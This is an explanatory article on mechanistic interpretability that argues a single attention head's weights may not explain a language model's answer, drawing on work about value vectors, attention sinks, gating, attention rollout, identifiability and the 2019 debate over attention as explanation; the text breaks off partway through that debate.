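# Why one attention head's weights may not explain a language model's answer

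## What an attention head computes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would fit next. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. The weights in this average, called attention weights, are never negative and add up to one. The head's attention pattern is the full table of these weights, with a row for each position that gathers information and a column for each position it can gather from.

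Attention patterns are easy to plot and often look sensible. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and included some patterns in an appendix. Later researchers found heads that seemed to follow grammar, such as one that linked verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake"). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how people came to treat such plots as explanations. They assumed, usually without saying so, that if a model attends strongly to a token, the token must matter for its decision.

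Here is a typical case. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gets the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". Someone plots one head's pattern, sees that at the final "to" most of the weight falls on "Mary", and concludes that the model attended to "Mary", so that is why it answered "Mary". The conclusion needs three links to hold:

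1. The weights determine the head output, the vector that the head writes at the current position.
2. The head output makes a real difference to the residual stream, the running vector at that position, to which every other head and every MLP layer also adds.
3. That difference is what lifted the score of "Mary" above the alternatives.

A head's attention weights depend on what earlier parts of the model computed, and those earlier computations may explain the model's answer better than the weights do.

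### Where a head looks

A lookup table converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. (Many newer models build position into the attention step instead.) The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each position keeps its own vector through all the layers.

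A head has learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. It multiplies each position's vector by them to get a query, a key and a value vector. Loosely, the query stands for what a position is looking for, the key for what a position offers to a search, and the value for what the head will take from it. Stacking these vectors as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the attention weights are

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

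where $d$ is the length of a query. Each entry of $QK^\top$ is the dot product of one query with one key, and it is large when the two point the same way. The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. Models that predict the next token also set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so a head can only look backwards or at its own position.

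The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 on three positions become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth position with a score of 3 lowers the first weight from 0.67 to 0.24, even though its query and key are the same as before. An attention weight is therefore a share of the row's total, and it depends on every score in the row.

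### What a head copies

The weights alone produce nothing. The head uses them to average the value vectors and then multiplies the result by an output matrix:

$$\text{head output} = A\,V\,W_O$$

At the final "to", the head multiplies each earlier token's value vector by that token's weight, adds the results, and applies $W_O$. The original paper instead described the layer as joining the weighted sums from all its heads end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one big matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is the same computation. The big matrix can be split into one block per head, which makes the layer's output a sum of separate head outputs. It therefore makes sense to talk about what one head contributes.

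Their other observation matters more for reading attention weights. Writing $X$ for the vectors that the head reads, the formulas become

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X\,W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{head output} = A\,X\,W_V W_O$$

An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$, and its value and output matrices only through $W_V W_O$. The first product, the query-key part, determines which positions the head attends to. The second, the value-output part, determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. An attention pattern shows the result of the query-key part and contains no information about the value-output part.

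Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, store all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the small models they studied, which have no MLP layers, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens.

This split can cause errors. Suppose one head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". It attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and copies information that favours both endings. Because that information is the same whichever word the head attends from, the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their one-layer models.

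A head with its weight on "Mary" is sometimes copying the name. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues classed 10 as copying heads, meaning roughly that they raise the scores of the tokens they attend to. They based this on a summary statistic of the matrices, which they call imperfect but which agreed with their inspection by hand. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that pick up some mix of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. Such a head could put the same weight on "Mary" and pass on only that the person is a woman. In the original transformer, each head also reduces a position's 512-entry vector to a value vector with 64 entries, so most of what the position holds does not get through.

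Beyond the first layer, saying that a head "attended to the word" is a simplification. The head attends to a position, and the vector there may hold information that heads in earlier layers moved from other tokens. In the example, the vector at the second "John" can carry information about all the preceding text, including the fact that the name has already appeared once.

### From the residual stream to an answer

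The head output goes into the residual stream by addition. If $x$ is the residual stream at one position on entering a layer, then

$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

The layer's output is its input plus the sum of all its head outputs plus the output of its MLP layer. The MLP layer takes a vector that already includes those head outputs, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A head can therefore affect the answer by changing what this MLP layer computes, or what the heads and MLP layers in later layers compute.

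Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one component writes stays there for later ones to read unless something removes it. They saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information by reading it and writing its negative. The second or third link can therefore break if a later component cancels the vector a head writes.

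After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The result is one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A softmax over the logits gives probabilities. And since the final residual stream is a sum, the logits are one too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

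$$\text{logits} = x_0 W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head output}\cdot W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \text{MLP output}\cdot W_U$$

where $x_0$ is the vector that entered the first layer. A head's term in this sum is its direct effect, which leaves out anything the head does by way of later components. The equation also skips a detail. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream just before the unembedding, dividing it by a measure of its overall spread, and every component affects that spread. The terms add up exactly only if one treats the divisor as a constant.

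A logit means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate answer minus that of another and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured it for GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences like the Mary and John example, which comes from their paper *Interpretability in the Wild*. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times that of the other name, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because tokens other than the two names received much of the rest.

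The logit difference helps explain why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", which is usually what people want to know when they point to an attention pattern. It does not detect a head that signals "a name comes next" and raises both names' logits equally, though without that head the model might not have produced a name.

### How many heads there are

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Leaving aside constant bias terms, its logits are a sum of 157 vectors: one from each head, one from each of the 12 MLP layers, and one from the input. The head shown in an attention plot supplies one of these vectors.

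In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in total. The model derives from the Qwen2.5 family, and according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), each layer of that family's 14-billion-parameter version has 8 sets of keys and values. Five heads therefore share each set and differ in their queries and output matrices. The responses that Bogdan and colleagues collected averaged 4,208 tokens. For a text of that length, one head's attention pattern holds about 8.9 million weights, and the patterns of all 1,920 heads hold about 17 billion.

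Some of the newest models are even larger, and the formulas above fit them less well. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 61 layers with 128 query heads each, or 7,808 heads in total. Some of those layers condense every 128 tokens into a single entry before attending, so an attention weight there doesn't correspond to any single token. The model also replaces the single residual stream with four parallel ones and mixes them from layer to layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such designs.

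Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, departs further from GPT-2's design. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention, which compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state instead of keeping a growing list of positions to look back over. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that its layers attend over the outputs of earlier layers instead of using the running sum. Findings from GPT-2 may well hold in these models, but researchers need to test whether they do.

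### Observing and intervening

Researchers observe an attention pattern during an ordinary run of the model. Saying that the pattern explains the answer implies that the answer would have been different without it, which observation alone cannot show. To test this, researchers intervene by changing something inside the run, letting the rest recompute, and checking whether the answer changes. The usual methods are ablation, which replaces a component's output with a neutral or unrelated value, and activation patching, which inserts a value from a run on another input.

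In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights directly. In every head of every layer, they added a constant to the pre-softmax scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. At the strongest setting, attention on these tokens rose by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model got no better or worse at using their context, a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA showed early signs of harm, and gains and losses in a fourth model, OPT-1.3B, roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of the attention they receive. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the missing effects on behaviour were at distances of 40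 to 90. Changing all heads at once could also help in some heads and hurt in others. The experiment is decent evidence that average attention across a whole model is a poor guide to what the model uses, but weak evidence about any single head.

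## Why a high attention weight need not mean a large contribution

Suppose that at the final "to", one head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. Token A's value adds 0.2 to the answer's score per unit of weight, and token B's adds 5. Token A then contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and token B contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Token B supplies nearly three quarters of what the head adds to the score, although someone reading the attention plot would name token A as the main contributor.

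The 0.2 and the 5 come from the value-output part of the head, which the plot leaves out. Let $\alpha_j$ be the weight on position $j$, $v_j$ its value vector, and $u$ the column of the unembedding matrix for "Mary" minus the column for "John". If one treats the final normalisation as a constant, position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_j\,(v_j W_O \cdot u)$$

to the logit difference. The term in brackets can be large, close to zero or negative. If token A's were −0.2, the head would attend mostly to a token that lowered the answer's score. And this is only the direct effect.

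### The length and direction of a value vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed an early correction, which multiplies each weight $\alpha_j$ by the length of the vector it scales, $v_j W_O$. The result, $\|\alpha_j v_j W_O\|$, is often called norm-weighted attention. They tested it on BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. In the head where vector lengths varied most, the longest vector was about 13 times the length of the shortest, so equal weights could produce contributions of very different sizes.

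Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on punctuation and on the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at these positions were mostly short, so they contributed little information. For the separator, higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights hardly differed. BERT was therefore reducing the contribution of common words through vector length, which attention plots don't show.

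A vector's contribution to the logit difference also depends on its direction. A short vector that points along $u$ adds more than a very long one at right angles to $u$, which adds nothing. In the running example, a head might copy a long vector from "store" that records that a place has been mentioned. Norm-weighted attention would rank "store" highly, though the vector might do nothing to favour "Mary" over "John".

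Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, added direction to the measure. Write $\tilde v_j$ for $v_j W_O$ and $o$ for the summed output of all the heads in a layer. The contribution of position $j$ through one head is then

$$c_j = \alpha_j \times \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o\|} \times \cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The contributions of all heads and positions sum to 1, and a negative contribution means that the token opposes the layer's output.

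In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in these contributions, or 44.9% when the first token was excluded. Multiplying the weights by length raised the latter figure to 57.9%, while multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83.4%, so direction mattered more than length. These percentages don't validate the measure, because $c_j$ is defined as the product of the three factors. Cunningham and Cirone ran a better test. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest or lowest ranked to zero, and checked how much worse four models became at predicting text. Their measure identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst.

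Even so, $c_j$ compares a token's vector with the layer's output, not with the answer. A token could supply most of that output without contributing to the difference between "Mary" and "John", so explaining that difference requires $u$.

### Attention sinks

The first token often receives a great deal of attention but contributes little, which is why attention weights explain so much less once it is included. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 46.7% of all attention in a 15-billion-parameter model went to the first token, and 83% in one layer.

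The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to one, and no finite score gives a weight of exactly zero. If nothing in the text were relevant to a head and all its scores were equal, it would write the average of all the value vectors into the residual stream, which would probably be unhelpful. A head can avoid this if one position has a high score and a value vector close to zero. With 100 positions, a score 10 above all the others is enough for that position to get 99.6% of the weight, and the head then writes almost nothing. The first position suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

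*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this argument for a task where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention weight on one fixed token, called a sink, wherever there is no trigger. Models with several layers need a sink in at least one layer. Trained models that replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to one solved the task equally well without sinks.

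Experiments on language models mostly support the view that softmax causes attention sinks by making the weights add up to one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator, which lets the weights add up to less than one. This change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. But two results suggest that softmax isn't the only cause. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained a sink in several heads even when they had a learned slot that could absorb spare weight. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, a type of model that has no softmax attention. That result relies on an attention-like table reconstructed from Mamba's computations, so the two kinds of sink may not have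 the same cause.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the first token's high score to a few early MLP layers, which write enormous values, known as massive activations, into the vectors of a few tokens. Later layers normalise these vectors before using them, which makes them almost identical whatever the text. Their keys are then nearly constant too, and many heads have queries that match those keys. Sinks can apparently form in other ways as well. In one variant that Qiu and colleagues trained, the average size of the largest activations fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

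### Whether sinks do anything

If a sink's value vector is close to zero, removing the sink's contribution should make little difference to the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tests this in models that take both images and text. In most of the model families, sinks in the image took 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3 to 16% of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the vector's direction. Google's Gemma-4 was an exception. In some of its layers, which attend only to a window of nearby tokens, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, so removing their contribution changed the output's direction a lot.

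Cunningham and Cirone argue that attention sinks affect the output even when their value vectors are short. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point slightly the same way, while the first token's value vector tends to point slightly the opposite way. Many tiny weights on ordinary tokens could therefore add up to an unwanted push in their shared direction, which the sink partly cancels. When they shrank the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30, the model got steadily worse at predicting text. This is good evidence that these vectors matter in total, but weaker evidence about any one head, because the change affected every head in 29 layers at once and small effects could have accumulated.

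Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, separated the effect of a sink's weight from the effect of its value. They studied vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and found two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention plot:

- No-op sinks have very short value vectors, and a head that attends to one writes almost nothing.
- Broadcast sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and a head that attends to one writes much the same vector at many positions.

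Setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed little, but stopping the head from attending to the sink was disruptive. A no-op sink therefore matters because it keeps weight off other positions, whose values the head would otherwise copy. This would also explain why, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts, a language model processing a long stream of text breaks down if the first few tokens drop out of its memory.

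Broadcast sinks did contribute something, but replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different image made much less difference than inserting an ordinary value, so most of what it supplied was probably the same for every image. Su and colleagues describe similar findings in language models, where a sink supplies nearly the same vector across positions and texts. Such a vector could favour "Mary" over "John", but it would do so equally in a sentence where "John" was correct, so it can't explain why the model chose "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another.

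### What a gate changes

If sinks exist because a head cannot switch itself off, a model with an off switch should not need them. Qiu and colleagues added one. Their gate multiplies the weighted sum of values before it reaches the output matrix:

$$\text{gated head output} = \big(AV \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)\big)\,W_O$$

Here $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate depends on the vector at the current position, so a head can be nearly off at one word and on at the next. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the average gate value was 0.116. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in the layer where it had been 83%, it fell to 4%. The model also became slightly better at predicting text.

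In one variant, they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, and the first token still received 45.1% of the attention. Removing the sink required a gate that could shut the head off. This is some of the most direct evidence that sinks substitute for an off switch.

Gating makes attention plots cleaner, but it adds another factor that the plots don't show. A gated head could put a weight of 0.9 on "Mary" and still write almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed. The version above has a separate gate for every entry of the vector, so it can also change the vector's direction. It might shrink token A's contribution and leave token B's almost unchanged.

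Gating does not remove every kind of sink. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained with gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

### Attending to a position is not attending to its word

An attention weight doesn't show how much a position contributes or what information it holds. After the first layer, the position's vector also carries information from other tokens.

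Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured the difference this makes. They used gradients, which show how sensitive an output is to small changes in an input, and kept to texts of at most 64 tokens, because in longer texts different attention weights can give the same head output. They first compared each head's attention weights with its sensitivity to the vectors it reads, and found a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. This agreement follows partly from how gradients work. A small change to any vector passes through the same value matrix and is then scaled by the attention weight, so a head would still be highly sensitive to a sink whose value vector is near zero.

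They then measured sensitivity to the original words, and much of the agreement disappeared. BERT's early layers attended mostly to preceding positions and its later layers mostly to following ones. But the influence of the original words was spread much more evenly after layer 4. The later layers were attending to following positions whose vectors already held information about the preceding text.

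In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA 3.1-8B lists of numbers in which the steps between neighbours eventually repeat. One list contains "411, 417, 409" and ends with "444, 450". The earlier numbers go up by 6 and then down by 8, so the number after 450 should be 442. To answer, the model draws on the position of "409". An attention plot would suggest that the number 409 matters, but the model needs the step of −8.

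The vector at that position holds the −8. From about the seventh layer onwards, a simple linear formula fitted to the stored vectors could recover the step. To check whether the model uses it, Chowdhury and colleagues ran the model on a list of only 100s. They inserted the vectors from the "409" position of the first run, along with the queries that make the final position attend to that position. The model became more likely to answer 100 plus the stored step, which is 92 in this example. They used 100 lists that the model had already completed correctly, so the result shows how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often it does.

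### Attention rollout

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed a correction for mixing in 2020. Their method, attention rollout, follows attention back through the layers. Suppose that in the second layer the final "to" gives a weight of 0.8 to the second "John", and that in the first layer the second "John" gave 0.7 to the first "John". The route from the final "to" back to the first "John" then scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. To add up all such routes, rollout averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting tables together:

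$$A_{\text{rollout}} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \left(A^{(l)} + I\right)$$

$A^{(l)}$ is the average attention pattern of layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for what each position keeps in its own residual stream. Implementations usually rescale each row so that it sums to one.

Rollout accounts for the fact that positions hold mixtures. But it multiplies only attention weights, so it would repeat the mistake in the two-token example by counting token A for 0.9 and token B for 0.1. It leaves out the MLP layers, as Pascual and colleagues point out. It also treats a layer's attention and the existing residual stream as equally important, whatever the lengths of their vectors. Since no entry can be negative, it cannot show one token cancelling another. It produces the same map for every possible answer, so it cannot explain why the model ranked "Mary" above "John".

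Attention sinks make this worse. If each position after the first gives 46.7% of its attention to the first token in every layer of a 12-layer model that reads left to right, rollout with rescaled rows would attribute about 96% of the final position's information to the first token. It would do so even if that token's value vectors were all zero.

Later researchers have tried to repair parts of rollout. *GMAR* (2025) weights each head by how sensitive the predicted class is to it, rather than treating all heads as equally important. One test showed an image classifier only the regions that each method's map marked as important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, so a smaller drop is better. The average drop was 25.8% with ordinary rollout and 22.1% with the better of two *GMAR* versions. Grad-CAM, an older gradient-based method that does not use rollout, had a drop of 22.6%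 and beat both *GMAR* versions on two of the other three measures. Weighting the heads seems to help, but it still leaves out the values and the MLP layers.

### The prime 31

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared attention with the effects of an intervention in a model small enough to study in detail. The model has two layers with four heads each, and it classifies elliptic curves, which are equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Some of these equations have finitely many solutions in fractions (rank 0). Others have infinitely many, which in the simplest case all derive from one basic solution (rank 1). The model takes 128 numbers about a curve as input and predicts which of these two ranks the curve has, with about 99% accuracy. The number at each prime position $p$ reflects how many solutions the equation has in arithmetic modulo $p$. A special position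 at the front collects the information the model uses for its answer.

Konda took a rank 0 curve and a rank 1 curve, inserted the residual stream at one position from the first run into the second, and measured how far the model's score moved towards its score for the rank 0 curve. An effect of 1 would mean all the way. These are the averages over 200 pairs, next to the attention from one head in the first layer:

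| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The position for 31 had the largest effect, though it received almost none of this head's attention. The position for 11 received the most attention in the table but was not among the ten with the largest effects. Those ten included the positions for three numbers that are not prime (9, 25 and 26).

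This striking mismatch is not a clean test of a single head, because patching a position changes the input to every head that attends to it, and another head might attend to 31. The effects are also small, so the order of 31 and 13 may not mean much. The low score for 11 is also odd because Konda found that the most informative neuron in the second MLP layer weights the primes almost exactly in proportion to $\log p / p$, a known formula that gives 11 about twice the weight of 31.

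The attention weights correctly showed that primes mattered, but not which primes the answer depended on. Konda trained 50 such models, and 198 of their 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to other numbers. This makes sense mathematically, because the values at the primes determine all the others.

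## How different attention weights can give the same answer

Suppose a head reads three tokens whose values are 1, 2 and 3. With weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5), it computes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. With weights of (0, 1, 0), it also computes 2. An attention plot would show no weight on the middle token in the first case and all the weight on it in the second. But the rest of the model receives the same number either way, so the model gives the same answer.

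Different attention weights can give the same output even though a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) both give 2, as do any weights of the form $(t, 1-2t, t)$. Knowing the value vectors, which attention plots leave out, doesn't remove this ambiguity.

Critics of using attention weights as explanations argue that if very different weights would have led to the same answer, the weights the model used cannot be the reason for it. Defenders reply that a trained head might be unable to produce those other weights, and that an explanation can be correct without being the only one possible.

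### When the output does not determine the weights

Changing the weights from (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5) adds (0.5, −1, 0.5) to them. These three numbers add up to zero, so the weights still add up to one. Their products with the values 1, 2 and 3 also add up to zero, so the output stays the same.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, extended this argument to real heads. Let $a$ be the row of weights at one position, and let $T = VW_O$ be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after the output matrix. Adding a change $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves the head output as it was if

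$$\tilde a\,T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde a \cdot \mathbf{1} = 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If value vectors have $d_v$ entries, the first condition amounts to at most $d_v$ equations, and the second adds one more. With $n$ tokens there are $n$ weights to adjust, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change satisfy both conditions. In the three-token example that makes one direction. With 1,024 tokens and value vectors of 64 entries, the size in BERT and GPT-2 small, it makes at least 959.

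The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so any small enough step in one of these directions is allowed, which gives infinitely many alternatives. But the step can't be so large that it pushes a weight below zero, and in a long text many weights start out tiny. The proof therefore shows that alternatives exist, but they may all be close to the original weights.

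This argument is weakest when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. In the three-token example, only the weights (1, 0, 0) give an output of 1. More generally, if a head puts all its weight on one token, no other weights give the same output unless that token's value vector is a weighted average of the others. A plot with almost all the weight on "Mary" could be such a case.

The proof also requires a long enough text, at least 66 tokens for a head with 64-entry value vectors. The Mary and John sentence has only 14 tokens up to the final "to", so the head output does determine the weights unless the value vectors happen to line up in an unusual way.

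However, explaining why the model preferred "Mary" to "John" may not require the whole head output. The head's direct effect on the logit difference is a single number, a weighted sum with one term per position, as in the three-token example. The 14 weights now have to satisfy only two equations, so they can change in 12 directions. These changes keep the direct effect constant but alter the rest of the head's output. Later components may use that output, so the total effect could still change.

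As a partial remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that does not affect the head's output. They call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it equals ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the difference grows as texts get longer. The heavy weight on the separator in BERT's middle layers disappears in effective attention, as expected from the separator's short value vectors in those layers.

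Effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, efficient attention, whose weights are never negative and add up to one. Both methods give everyone the same set of weights for a given output by choosing, for mathematical convenience, one of the many sets that produce that output.

### Whether the head could produce the alternatives

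The proof lets the weights take any values, but a head has to compute them from its queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this rules out many of the alternative weights. $Q$ and $K$ have 64 columns each, so the full table of scores, $QK^\top$, has rank at most 64, and every row is a combination of the same 64 or fewer rows. For a text longer than 64 tokens, an arbitrary attention pattern usually needs a table of higher rank.

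To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and picked IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative attention patterns using Brunner and colleagues' method and calculated the scores needed to produce each pattern. The scores always formed a matrix of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of these patterns.

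That is a serious objection to the original proof, but it doesn't show that the weights are unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues generated the alternatives at random, and random tables are very unlikely to have a low rank. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof suggested, but that other weights could still give the same output.

The rank limit also applies to the whole attention pattern, whereas explaining one answer usually involves only the row for the final position. Changing the final position's query while keeping the keys fixed changes that row alone. In the 14-token sentence, a query with 64 entries can produce almost any set of weights, provided that none of the 14 keys is a linear combination of the others. The head can then change its weights in all 12 directions that preserve the direct effect.

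For long texts, the objection that a head could not have produced the alternative weights is fairly strong if those weights must preserve the head's whole output, but weak if they need only preserve its direct effect on the answer. This follows from a rough count of equations. The query has 64 adjustable numbers. Preserving the whole output takes 64 equations, which usually leaves no room for a gradual change, while preserving only the direct effect takes one, which leaves 63 directions in which the query can change. Even then, the model might never compute the required query for that text.

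Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to make the weights unique by enlarging the value vectors to 512 entries, and found no loss of accuracy on ten text classification tasks. In the standard design, shrinking queries and keys from 64 entries to a single number raised accuracy on the film reviews from 80.3% to 88.4%. A head with one-number keys can only rank tokens in one order or its reverse. Very simple attention is apparently enough for some of these tasks, and the best-known experiments on attention as explanation used similar tasks.

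### The 2019 debate

Most of the models in those experiments were recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word, updating a vector at each step. Usually, one network read the text forwards and another read it backwards, and together they produced a vector for every word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

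In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For a recurrent network reading film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effects of deletion. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was lower in the recurrent network because it lets every word influence the vector at every position. The same mixing occurs in the later layers of a transformer.

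Next they kept the word vectors fixed and changed the weights. In one negative review, the attention plot highlighted the word "waste". When they shuffled the weights 100 times, the predicted probability that the review was positive changed by a median of 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the predicted probability stayed at 0.01.

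The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two sets of weights, from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. In "Attention is not Explanation", the adversarial weights came close to the maximum for many texts. One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually did change the prediction, probably because the prediction depended on a few words in the notes.

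Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the items with the highest weights mattered most. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Some of their networks attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. For these, they changed only the sentence weights. In 84 to 90% of documents, neither zeroing the highest sentence weight nor, separately, zeroing a random one changed the prediction. This might only mean that several sentences contained enough evidence for it.

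In another test, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the prediction changed. In 10 of 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Attention weights did carry some information, since the top-weighted item usually affected the output more than a random one. Serrano and Smith call the weights a noisy guide to importance.

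Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen adversarial weights separately for each text, without involving the part of the model that computes weights. Nobody had shown that a single trained model could produce them. They therefore tried to train one, using the loss

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

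The first term measures how far the new model's predictions $\hat y_a$ are from the original's, $\hat y_b$. The second rewards the new model for having attention weights that differ from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

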